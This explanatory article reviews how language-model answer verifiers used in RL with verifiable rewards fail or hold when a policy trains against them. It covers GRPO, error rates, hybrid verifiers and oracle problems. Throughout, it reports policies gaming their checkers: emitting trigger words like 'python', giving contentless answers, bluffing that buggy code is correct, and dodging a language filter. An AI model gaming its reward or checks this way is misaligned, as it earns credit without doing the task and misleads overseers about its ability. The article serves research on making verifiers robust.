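# Which model-based answer verifiers collapse and which hold when a language model trains against them

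## How a language model serves as an answer checker in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way of training a language model to reason better. The model in training, called the policy, answers questions whose correct answers, called reference answers, are already known. A checker, called the verifier, compares each answer with the reference answer, and training makes answers that pass more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making RLVR popular and describes RLVR as the basis of most open reasoning models.

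Early verifiers were programs that compared strings or numbers by fixed rules. In much recent work, the verifier is a second language model that reads the reference answer and the policy's answer and returns a verdict. A language model can handle answers written in far more ways, but it can also accept responses that no such program would, and a policy that happens to produce one earns a reward. Some training runs have ended with a policy that writes nothing useful and still scores well. In others, the verifier's verdicts tracked correctness throughout training.

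### The training loop

In each training step, the policy writes several responses to each question in a batch, sampled with some randomness so that they differ. The verifier compares each response with the reference answer and gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. The training algorithm converts the rewards into a weight for each response, called the advantage, and adjusts the policy to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The adjusted policy then answers the next batch. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of verifiers for mathematics, used 1,024 questions per batch and 8 responses to each, which required 8,192 verdicts per batch.

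Most of the work on verifiers computes the advantage with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each response against the other responses to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Every token (word or fragment of a word) in the response receives the same advantage, so when the checker accepts a final answer, training reinforces the whole response, including any faulty steps.

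Suppose the policy writes 8 responses and the verifier accepts 3. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each accepted response gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each rejected response gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. The standard deviation here is computed by dividing by the group size, as in the statement of GRPO in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by 7 instead of 8 gives +1.21 and −0.72, and *OR Else* (2026) counts this choice among the things that affect the estimate. Under either convention, the formula has no term for whether the verifier was right, so a wrong response that the verifier accepts gets the same value as a correct one.

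In GRPO, the size of a response's advantage depends on how rare acceptance is within its group. If the verifier accepts only 1 response of 8, that response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the biases of GRPO, because the standard deviation shrinks and the advantages grow when nearly all or nearly none of the responses pass. This matters for unreliable verifiers because, on a question the policy cannot solve, a single wrongly accepted response gets the largest positive advantage possible in a group of eight. If all eight responses get the same reward, the group carries no signal, and some training recipes discard it.

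GRPO limits how far one batch can move the policy by clipping the ratio between a token's new and old probability, so changes beyond a set range bring no further gain. The version in *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a fixed earlier copy of itself. Huang and colleagues used the clipping but set the penalty to zero, so nothing in their objective kept the policy near its starting point over a long run.

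### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Huang and colleagues give an example of each. In the false negative, the policy had to find an angle, and a rule-based verifier rejected its answer of 45° when the reference answer was π/4. In the false positive, the reference answer to a sum was 0.3, and the policy submitted a single character, such as an opening brace. The verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained for the job, wrote several paragraphs interpreting the character as "a set containing a single element, which is 0.3", and accepted it.

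Accepting a wrong response and rejecting a correct one distort a group's advantages differently. Suppose three of eight responses are correct. A verifier without errors would give the correct responses an advantage of +1.29 and the others −0.77. If it also accepts one wrong response, all four accepted responses get +1.00 and the other four get −1.00. If it instead rejects one correct response, that response falls from +1.29 to −0.58, and the two that still pass rise to +1.73. Training then still reinforces only correct responses, though fewer of them, whereas accepting a wrong response reinforces that response too. Gupta and Joshi read the literature as showing that the harm from accepting a wrong response depends mainly on whether the policy can learn to produce that kind of response again.

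Studies of verifiers usually report these errors as precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, so false positives lower it. Recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, so false negatives lower it.

### Why models replaced rules

Rule-based verifiers have very high precision but uneven recall. Huang and colleagues tested three commonly used ones: a simple string matcher from the training library Verl, and two programs, from the Qwen team and Hugging Face, that also parse mathematical notation. Their test set contained 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics datasets, labeled by GPT-4o. On a sample of 1,000 examples, GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). On responses from a strong reasoning model, all three verifiers had a precision of about 0.99 or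 higher. Recall ranged from 0.92 to 0.95 on the easiest dataset. On the harder Skywork-OR1, it was 0.78 for the string matcher, 0.86 for the Qwen program and 0.88 for the Hugging Face program. On WebInstruct-Verified, which covers general science, recall was 0.35, 0.58 and 0.47, in the same order.

Most of the misses are correct answers written in a different form from the reference. One reference answer was the symbol C with indices n and 4, the number of ways to choose 4 things from n. The policy wrote the same quantity as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 and got no reward. Other mismatches come from units, such as "3 hours" against "180 minutes". Recall was also lower on responses from stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the harder questions that only strong models solve. If that is right, the problem grows during training.

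Other measurements also found verifier errors, at widely varying rates. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in ways guaranteed to preserve their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was a false negative. Four widely used verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the Hugging Face program agreed with the true labels on about ten of 168 test cases (5.95%). Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that a rule-based verifier had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct.

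Rule-based verifiers also produce false positives. One verifier in Xin's audit accepts a number that is off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger, because its rounding tolerance grows with the size of the number.

The case for using a model is strongest where answers are long or varied, and weaker where they are short numbers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared verifiers on VerifyBench, a benchmark with human labels. Hugging Face's rule-based program was right 67.0% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, 94.3%. On the benchmark's hard subset, their accuracy was much closer, at 76.0% and 78.3%, although the model still led by 72.6 to 60.2 on macro F1, which gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight. On MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that a rule-based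 verifier rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Replacing rules with a model can thus improve recall while adding false positives, and sometimes it does not improve recall either. When recall does improve, the policy can benefit. In one of Huang and colleagues' runs, adding a model as a second checker raised the policy's average benchmark score from 55.0 to 57.3.

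### Four kinds of model-based verifier

A **fine-tuned verifier** is a model, usually of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained on labelled examples to judge whether an answer matches the reference. Two such models are xVerify-3B-Ia, which has 3 billion parameters, and Multi-sub RM, which has 7 billion and was trained on 160,000 examples labelled by a much larger model.

A **prompted judge** is a general-purpose model not trained for the task. A prompt tells it what to compare and how to reply. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a prompted judge, and a policy they trained against it collapsed. Their prompt told it to compare only the final answers, ignore formatting differences, and reply YES or NO with no explanation.

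A **reasoning verifier** writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), ByteDance's report on its reasoning model of that name, describes one. ByteDance first built Seed-Verifier, which returns YES or NO directly, and then trained Seed-Thinking-Verifier to reason about whether two answers match, as one more task alongside mathematics problems. Seed-Verifier was inconsistent about whether 524288 matches 2¹⁹, and ByteDance reports that the reasoning version gives consistent results on such pairs. On 456 cases with human labels, the reasoning version was right 99.3% of the time and the direct one 82.7%. This test favours the reasoning version because ByteDance picked the cases from those that Seed-Verifier could not handle stably. On the training examples, both were above 98%.

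An **ensemble** combines several verdicts into one. Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reason through each case five times and took the majority verdict. Earlier, in *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Lunjun Zhang and colleagues sampled several written critiques of the same solution and averaged their scores, using a verifier that saw no reference answer. An ensemble can also combine verdicts from different models, which helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

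These labels overlap. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that accepted the lone character, is fine-tuned and reasons before its verdict, whereas xVerify is fine-tuned and returns only the verdict. A verifier like xVerify is a direct-verdict verifier, which Huang and colleagues call discriminative. Whether a verifier is fine-tuned and whether it reasons are separate properties, so an experiment that changes both at once cannot show which one made the difference.

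### What the verifier is shown

Zhao and colleagues write the judge as a function J(q, a*, o) → {YES, NO}, where q is the question, a* the reference answer and o the policy's response. In practice developers feed the verifier different parts of this triple. The prompts that Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues print all include the reference answer and differ in the rest:

| Verifier | Question | Policy's text | Output |
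|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | yes | full solution | YES or NO |
| Multi-sub RM, fine-tuned | yes | final step only | YES or NO |
| Omni-Judge, fine-tuned | yes | full solution, with an instruction to look only at the marked final answer | verdict, then justification |
| general-verifier, fine-tuned | yes | student's answer | reasoning, then verdict |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, fine-tuned | yes | extracted answer | reasoning, then 1 or 0 |
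| Small untrained judges in Huang and colleagues' tests | no | extracted answer | reasoning, then 1 or 0 |

A verifier may need to see the question to judge an answer. Whether 45° and π/4 count as the same answer depends on whether the question asked for an angle, and outside mathematics a verifier often cannot tell whether two phrasings match without the question. But a model that sees the question may try to solve it or be distracted by it. Huang and colleagues left the question out for their untrained judges to reduce what they call overthinking. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving it out made judges accept responses with no content far less often, and they recommend doing so for mathematics.

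An extracted answer is short and takes little compute to check, but the verifier isn't given the reasoning, so it passes correct answers that the policy reached through invalid steps. Whether that is an error depends on what the developers meant to reward. Extraction itself can also fail. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

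### How a hybrid verifier routes an answer

A hybrid verifier checks an answer with rules first and runs a model only if the rules reject it. If the rules accept the answer, the reward is 1. Otherwise, the model's verdict becomes the reward. The model can therefore overturn a rejection but not an acceptance.

In Huang and colleagues' static tests, combining the Hugging Face rules with a small untrained judge gave higher recall than using either alone. On the mathematics dataset DeepscaleR, the judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had a recall of only 0.77, because small models tend to wrongly reject easy matches after reasoning about them. The rules had a recall of 0.94, and the hybrid 0.97. The hybrid's precision was slightly lower than that of the rules, at 0.986 compared with 0.995. The drop was larger on Skywork-OR1, from 0.988 to 0.954.

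Those totals make the model look better than it is, since the rules settle most cases before it runs. A hybrid verifier sends the model only the answers that the rules reject. On those answers in DeepscaleR, the same judge's precision was 0.70, so about three in ten of its acceptances were wrong. Nearly every wrong response in training fails the rules and reaches the model, including gibberish, so a hybrid verifier is about as vulnerable to nonsense as its model is.

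The second stage adds computing time. Huang and colleagues report that their hybrid increased training time by 25.7%. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, which also consults a 1.5-billion-parameter model only after the first stage rejects an answer, adds about 6% to the time of each training step.

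## What counts as collapse and what counts as holding

Researchers judge whether a verifier worked in training by comparing the training reward with true correctness over the run. The training reward is the average score the verifier gives the policy's responses, and true correctness is the share of those responses that are right. The training reward is always recorded, but true correctness usually isn't, so researchers estimate it with the oracle reward, which is the average score a more trusted judge, the oracle, gives the policy's responses. The oracle reward isn't used in training.

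In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for an estimate by using a task that a program can check exactly, adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added errors to a correct checker and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps while recording both rewards. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the unaltered checker. Training with the unaltered checker, called the clean run, shows what the policy could have learned without verifier errors.

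### Four outcomes

The names delay, plateau and collapse come from Egashira and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi add lower final accuracy, which is easy to confuse with a plateau. Each outcome is a relation between the two curves:

| Outcome | Training reward | True correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | rises more slowly than in a clean run | lags behind the clean run, then reaches about the same level |
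| Lower final accuracy | rises without pulling away from correctness | ends below the clean run |
| Plateau | rises, often to near its maximum | improves, then stops short of the clean run |
| Collapse | rises or stays high | falls, often to near zero |

False negatives often only delay learning, even when there are very many. In one test, Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject every correct answer written in English, so it rejected nearly all correct answers at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words, and both then improved at arithmetic. But false negatives can also cause a lasting loss. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy that ended at 51.82 when trained with a rule-based verifier and at 54.46 when a small model restored the correct answers the rules had missed.

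When the checker also accepted answers within a fixed relative error of the right one, the policy's performance plateaued. By about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all responses got the same reward and the policy had little left to learn from. Its arithmetic stayed at roughly the level it had reached. When the checker instead accepted any response containing the word "python", the policy unlearned the task. Gupta and Joshi report that it ended with 0.6% of answers correct, against 85.6% in the clean run. Egashira and colleagues reserve the term "complete collapse" for a fall to about the level of random guessing.

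A verifier holds if the reward it gives keeps tracking true correctness until the end of training. A rule-based verifier that rejects a steady share of correct answers can still hold, even if it leaves the policy weaker than it could have been.

Collapse is the only one of the four outcomes that can be identified from a single run, because correctness falls below its earlier level. Identifying a delay, a lower final accuracy or a plateau requires comparison with a clean run, which needs a correct checker. Developers often don't have one for the tasks on which they use model-based verifiers. A widening gap between the two rewards suggests a plateau, but it can't show how much further the policy would have improved.

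### Runs that are hard to classify

A run that stops too soon can make a delay look like a lower final accuracy. More training does not always close the gap, however. Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis in which the penalty for drifting from the starting model makes a policy trained on noisy rewards settle at an intermediate level, so the loss in accuracy may remain however long the run lasts.

Some runs described as collapses are failures to learn. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards on a random half of the questions, and the policy made no progress. Gupta and Joshi point out that with half the rewards flipped, a correct response is no more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one. The policy therefore had no signal to learn from and no weakness to exploit.

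A gap between training reward and correctness can also exist without the policy exploiting the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe a programming study in which incomplete tests let some wrong programs pass. The incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points and changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20, but the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps. A constant gap like this one reflects errors that the verifier makes anyway, whereas a growing gap is better evidence that the policy is learning to trigger them.

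Reporting only the best checkpoint of a run can hide a collapse. Huang and colleagues list benchmark scores this way, where a checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved partway through training. By that measure, the policy trained with their own fine-tuned verifier scored 55.6 on average, slightly above the 55.0 of the policy trained with rules alone. The same run later collapsed, which is visible only in the curves. A developer who stops at the best checkpoint can still get a usable policy, but its score describes the policy at its peak, before the verifier failed.

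Whether a run counts as collapsed also depends on the criterion. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy against a 30-billion-parameter judge and used two criteria. A run collapsed by false positives if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses out of 8,000, and by length if the responses in the last 30 steps averaged fewer than 30 words. Against the ordinary judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed by each criterion. Against a hardened version, none collapsed by false positives but 2 of 10 collapsed by length. Short responses are a common symptom of an exploited verifier, but the judge did not accept many wrong answers in those two runs.

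Counting false positives has problems too. When Li and colleagues switched to a 7-billion-parameter policy, three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives. All three counts are below the threshold, the last one barely, but Li and colleagues still call the result reward hacking, meaning that the policy earns reward by exploiting the checker. Neither criterion measures whether correctness fell, so a run can meet one of them without counting as a collapse in the table.

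### The oracle problem

A claim that a verifier held usually means that its training reward agreed with the oracle reward, and the oracle is often another language model. Two kinds of error can make the rewards agree even though the verifier is failing.

Let $c$ be the true share of correct responses. If the verifier wrongly accepts a share $a_V$ of all responses and wrongly rejects a share $b_V$, the training reward is $c + a_V - b_V$. The oracle reward is likewise $c + a_O - b_O$. The gap between them is

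$$(a_V - b_V) - (a_O - b_O)$$

and $c$ has dropped out. If a verifier wrongly accepts 5% of responses and wrongly rejects another 5%, its errors cancel and it shows no gap even against a perfect oracle. Comparing the two judges response by response, instead of comparing their averages, would reveal this. It would not reveal the other kind of error, in which the verifier and the oracle accept the same wrong responses.

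Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as their oracle, having it score responses to 1,000 sampled training questions at each checkpoint. GPT-4o's close agreement with human annotators was measured on responses collected before training, not on the single characters and gibberish that a collapsing policy writes. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepted responses with no content 14.6% of the time on average. The worst case was a sentence promising to solve the problem step by step, which GPT-4o accepted 53.6% of the time. At that rate, a policy that wrote only this sentence would earn an oracle reward above 0.5. These figures may not carry over exactly to the oracle, because Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a bare YES or NO, while Huang and colleagues asked it for a step-by-step comparison first.

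GPT-4o, the oracle, had also labelled the training data for the fine-tuned verifier that collapsed. Huang and colleagues kept only the examples whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's, about 20,000 of them. The verifier and the oracle therefore probably shared some errors, which would make the gap look smaller than it was. Because a gap still appeared and the oracle reward fell steeply, the finding of collapse is fairly safe. GPT-4o's scores are weaker evidence that a verifier held in the runs where no gap appeared.

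Using a stronger model or a panel of models does not solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which the policy's outputs also fooled the "gold" judge, and another in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that their nine votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

A crude oracle can be more useful than an accurate one if its errors differ in kind from the judge's. Li and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained the reference answer or matched it numerically. This rule rejects correct answers written in another form and accepts wrong solutions that happen to include the right number, so they rely on it only for the direction of a difference. But an empty response cannot contain the reference answer, so the rule correctly rejects the empty responses that made up 88% of the unhardened judge's false positives.

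Accuracy on separate benchmarks is another independent measure, though of something different. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the model may already have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A rising benchmark score therefore doesn't show that the verifier guided the policy well, but a falling score is stronger evidence that it guided the policy badly.

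### When "this verifier held" is informative

A single collapsed run is enough to show that a policy can exploit a verifier. A run without a collapse shows much less, because the verifier may be sound or the run may have failed to expose its weakness. How strongly such a run supports the verifier depends on how likely an exploitable verifier would have been to fail visibly under the same conditions.

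Researchers can see a collapse only if they also grade responses with a method independent of the verifier. An exact check is best, but a strict comparison with the reference answer or a person reading responses from late in training can also work. If the independent grader is a language model, researchers need to have tested it on contentless responses and on anything else known to fool the verifier.

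The run must also be long enough for the policy to find a weakness. In the three settings where Huang and colleagues saw their fine-tuned verifier fail, the rewards separated after about 200, 400 and 450 steps. Stopping the slowest run at step 400 would have made its verifier appear to hold. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that planted eight biases in judges. The policy exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. No number of steps is safe in general, partly because the amount of training per step varies. Huang and colleagues generated 8,192 responses per step, so their 450 steps came to about 3.7 million responses. Li and colleagues generated 16 per step, and their unhardened runs passed the threshold of 200 false positives near step 200 on average, after about 3,200 responses.

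Runs differ by chance, so testing whether a judge holds requires several random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as which responses the policy samples. With the same judge, policy and settings, 5 of the 10 unhardened runs of Li and colleagues collapsed on one mathematics dataset and 3 of 10 on an easier one. If the true rate of collapse is 30%, a single run will show no collapse 70% of the time, and three runs will all show none 34% of the time. It takes nine runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. Even ten runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a collapse rate of up to about 26%. Few studies run nearly that many seeds, partly because of the expense. Each run of Huang and colleagues occupied 32 high-end processors for about three days. Gupta and Joshi note that several central results in the field rest on one seed.

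Finally, the policy must produce the verifier's triggers often enough for training to reinforce them. Triggers are features of a response that make the verifier accept it whether or not it is correct. The small untrained judge in Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifier showed no gap in training, yet in a separate test it accepted meaningless symbols as answers 23.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit it. Strength may be the wrong measure, though, because in Li and colleagues' experiments the 7-billion-parameter policy exploited the judge less than the 0.5-billion-parameter one did. The larger policy could earn more of its reward by solving problems. The smaller policy exploited the 30-billion-parameter judge but never found the known weakness of another verifier, Omni-Judge, so that run could not show whether hardening Omni-Judge helped. Results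 from one family of models may not transfer to another, and 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model.

A result that meets these conditions still applies only to the verifier as the researchers deployed it. Huang and colleagues used general-verifier behind a rule-based check and gave it only the extracted answer, not the full solution. The resulting policy scored 60.6 on Skywork-OR1, compared with 58.7 with rules alone, and they describe no exploitation. When Li and colleagues used general-verifier as the reward, all five runs collapsed because the verifier invented final answers for solutions that broke off before giving one, then accepted them. Extraction may have protected the verifier in Huang's set-up, since a solution that breaks off early leaves little to extract, but the two set-ups differed in too many other ways to be sure.

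## Which verifier errors a policy can exploit

Verifier errors can slow training slightly or wipe out abilities the policy already had, depending in large part on whether the policy can influence them. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its chance of occurring depends only on whether the response is correct. If a checker reverses one verdict in five at random, the policy cannot make the errors more frequent by changing what it writes. They call an error systematic if it depends on the question or on the response, such as the response's format, length or use of a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, so the verifier's error rates can change during training.

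The main claim of Gupta and Joshi's survey is that the structure of a verifier's errors determines whether a run slows down, stalls or collapses, while the error rate determines only how much the policy loses within each of those outcomes. They consider exploitable false positives the most dangerous errors. These occur when wrong responses pass because of a trigger that the policy produces often enough for training to reinforce it.

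### Random errors and the signal factor J

Two rates describe a verifier with random errors. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that it rejects. A correct response earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between these averages is

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

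J, also called Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts wrong responses as often as correct ones, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often. In the MATH-500 comparison described earlier, J was 0.896 for the rule-based verifier and 0.502 for the language model.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J implies for GRPO. Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, anything that raises every response's expected reward equally has no effect. What remains is the difference between correct and wrong responses, which is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In a simplified model that sorts responses only into correct and wrong, the share $w$ of wrong responses changes at the rate

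$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. The other terms are never negative, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong responses die out. If J is zero, the policy drifts without learning. If J is negative, wrong responses take over. The size of J affects only the speed. When the verifier makes some false negatives, halving J at the same false-negative rate doubles the training time needed to reach a given low share of wrong responses. The formula also gives no change when $w$ is 1, so even a perfect verifier cannot teach the policy a question that it never answers correctly.

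Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs while they corrupted the verdicts. Accuracy on separate problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Training has a fixed length in practice, so slower learning still lowers accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that, at a J of 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. The formula allows two verifiers with the same J to give different results, because σ also depends on the mix of errors.

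Ang Lv and colleagues tested tolerance to random errors by reversing every verdict on a random share of questions, in an experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise. Reversing a share $f$ of verdicts gives a J of 1 − 2$f$. At 40%, J is only 0.2, yet Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without reversals. At 50%, J is zero, which explains the failure to learn described in the previous section. Both results fit the theory, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. A positive J therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn, even when the errors are random.

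How errors are distributed within a group also matters. In another study in the survey, reversing the rewards of whole groups at rates up to 15% left the policy within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered its performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues planted systematic errors in the exact checker for decimal sums described in the previous section, and random errors for comparison. Each training step used 64 questions with 4 responses each. After training, they tested each policy on 500 new questions with 16 responses each.

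| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B, % correct | OLMo3-7B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
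| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The random errors all had a J of 0.5 and lowered Qwen's score only slightly. OLMo lost 13.5 points to random false negatives and 6.1 to random false positives. Rad and colleagues found the opposite order, so neither kind of random error is clearly worse.

J cannot explain the collapse in the last row. The altered checker still accepted every correct answer, so its false-negative rate was zero and J could not be negative. Under the theory of random errors, the policy would at worst have stopped improving. That theory assumes that every wrong response to a question is equally likely to pass, but this checker always accepted wrong responses containing "python" and always rejected the other wrong ones.

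The two words had different effects because they were tied to different ways of answering. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then did the sum much as before, while one rewarded for "python" began to write code and make up the code's output. In one example, the python-rewarded policy answered −33.054 when the correct answer was 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They take all responses that contain a trigger $t$, compute each one's advantage using correct rewards, and average:

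$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

$S_t$ is the set of responses containing the trigger, and $A^*$ is the advantage an error-free checker would give. The value is positive when responses with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group and negative when they tend to be worse.

To see how well this predicts the outcome, they sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained policy and listed the three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. After they removed phrases containing symbols, 149 remained. They trained a separate policy with each of the 30 phrases that had a positive conditional advantage as the trigger, and did the same with about a quarter of the 119 that had a negative one. They describe four of the OLMo runs in detail:

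| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

"Reason step by" and "let me verify" have nearly the same conditional advantage, but the policy collapsed only with "reason step by", the more common phrase, and ended up copying the prompt over and over. With "let me verify", it learned to do the sums and stopped using the phrase. Phrases that accompanied good answers became more common regardless of their initial frequency, and training plateaued.

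Gupta and Joshi combine this into a single predictor, conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name both factors but do not multiply them, and the product does not rank the outcomes correctly. For the four phrases above, the most negative product (−0.017) coincided with collapse, the other negative one (−0.008) with the best result, and the positive ones (+0.011 and +0.033) with plateaus. The product helps locate collapses, but a higher value does not mean a better policy. The experiment also provides little evidence about triggers whose initial frequency is far below 5%, where many weaknesses of a real verifier probably lie.

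Whether a policy can exploit a verifier's error depends on the policy as well as the verifier. When Egashira and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, the "python" trigger had no effect because the policy never wrote the word during training. When the checker accepted approximately correct answers, the same model collapsed at all but the tightest tolerance, while the untuned models only plateaued. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the instruction-tuned model could already produce near misses and so gained nothing from improving.

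A checker with a lower error rate can do more damage. Halving the range of accepted near misses, by allowing them only above or only below the right answer, reduced the checker's errors at the start but left the policies worse at the end. One suggested explanation is that a one-sided range pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate. Some triggers are hard to hit. When the checker accepted any response whose length fell within a certain interval, most runs were only delayed, though intervals near the policy's usual length were easier to exploit. The main pattern held across three seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Occasional use of the correct checker rescued runs that had plateaued more easily than runs that had collapsed.

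### When training reinforces a trigger

Conditional advantage uses correct rewards, but training uses the verifier's rewards. Suppose the mean reward in a group is 0.4. A response with a trigger that the verifier always accepts earns 1, so its advantage is 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the verifier accepts the trigger only half the time and the answer is wrong, the expected reward is 0.5 and the expected advantage before that division is +0.1. As the policy solves more problems, the mean reward rises past 0.5, the half-accepted trigger's expected advantage becomes negative, and training suppresses it. A trigger that the verifier always accepts keeps a positive advantage until every response passes.

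Egashira and colleagues' tests fit this arithmetic. When the verifier accepted "python" half the time, the policies did not exploit it, and training was slightly slower than in a clean run. When the verifier accepted the word 80% of the time, Qwen first headed towards collapse, then began to recover after about step 100 and reached a lower level than in the clean run. If nearly all responses rely on a trigger that works 80% of the time, the mean reward is about 0.8, and a correct answer still has a raw advantage of about +0.2. If the trigger always works, a correct answer has no advantage, so training does not push the policy back towards correct answers. Gupta and Joshi argue that the policies did not exploit the half-accepted trigger because its conditional advantage was low, but that quantity does not depend on how often the verifier accepts the trigger.

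The policy also has to produce a trigger before training can reinforce it. If a trigger appears in 1 response in 100,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100,000 responses is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

Huang and colleagues' runs produced 100,000 responses in about 12 steps, and Egashira and colleagues' runs took about 390. At Li and colleagues' 16 responses per step, it would take 6,250 steps. A trigger that appears once gets only one update and may then fade. That update reinforces the trigger most on questions where all the other responses fail. The same verifier could therefore hold in a small run and collapse in a large one.

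Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar trade-off between a sure reward and an uncertain one. In one task, the policy said whether a program was correct. Answering "correct" always earned a reward $b$, even when the program had a bug. Answering "buggy" earned $r$, but only if the policy also supplied an input that made the program fail, which it managed with probability $p$. On a buggy program, answering "correct" earned more on average if $b > pr$, so they predicted that honest answers would survive if $pr/b$ was above 1. Across seven conditions, which also included logic problems and mathematics problems that the policy could decline to answer, no run that started with $pr/b$ above 1 ended in collapse.

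Some runs that started slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, because training raised $p$ before bluffs replaced the honest attempts. To check this, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control that rewarded "buggy" answers at random, at the policy's initial success rate, so improving brought no extra reward. In logic runs that started at 0.95, all four policies with the real checker recovered to between 68% and 85% honest answers, while all four controls collapsed.

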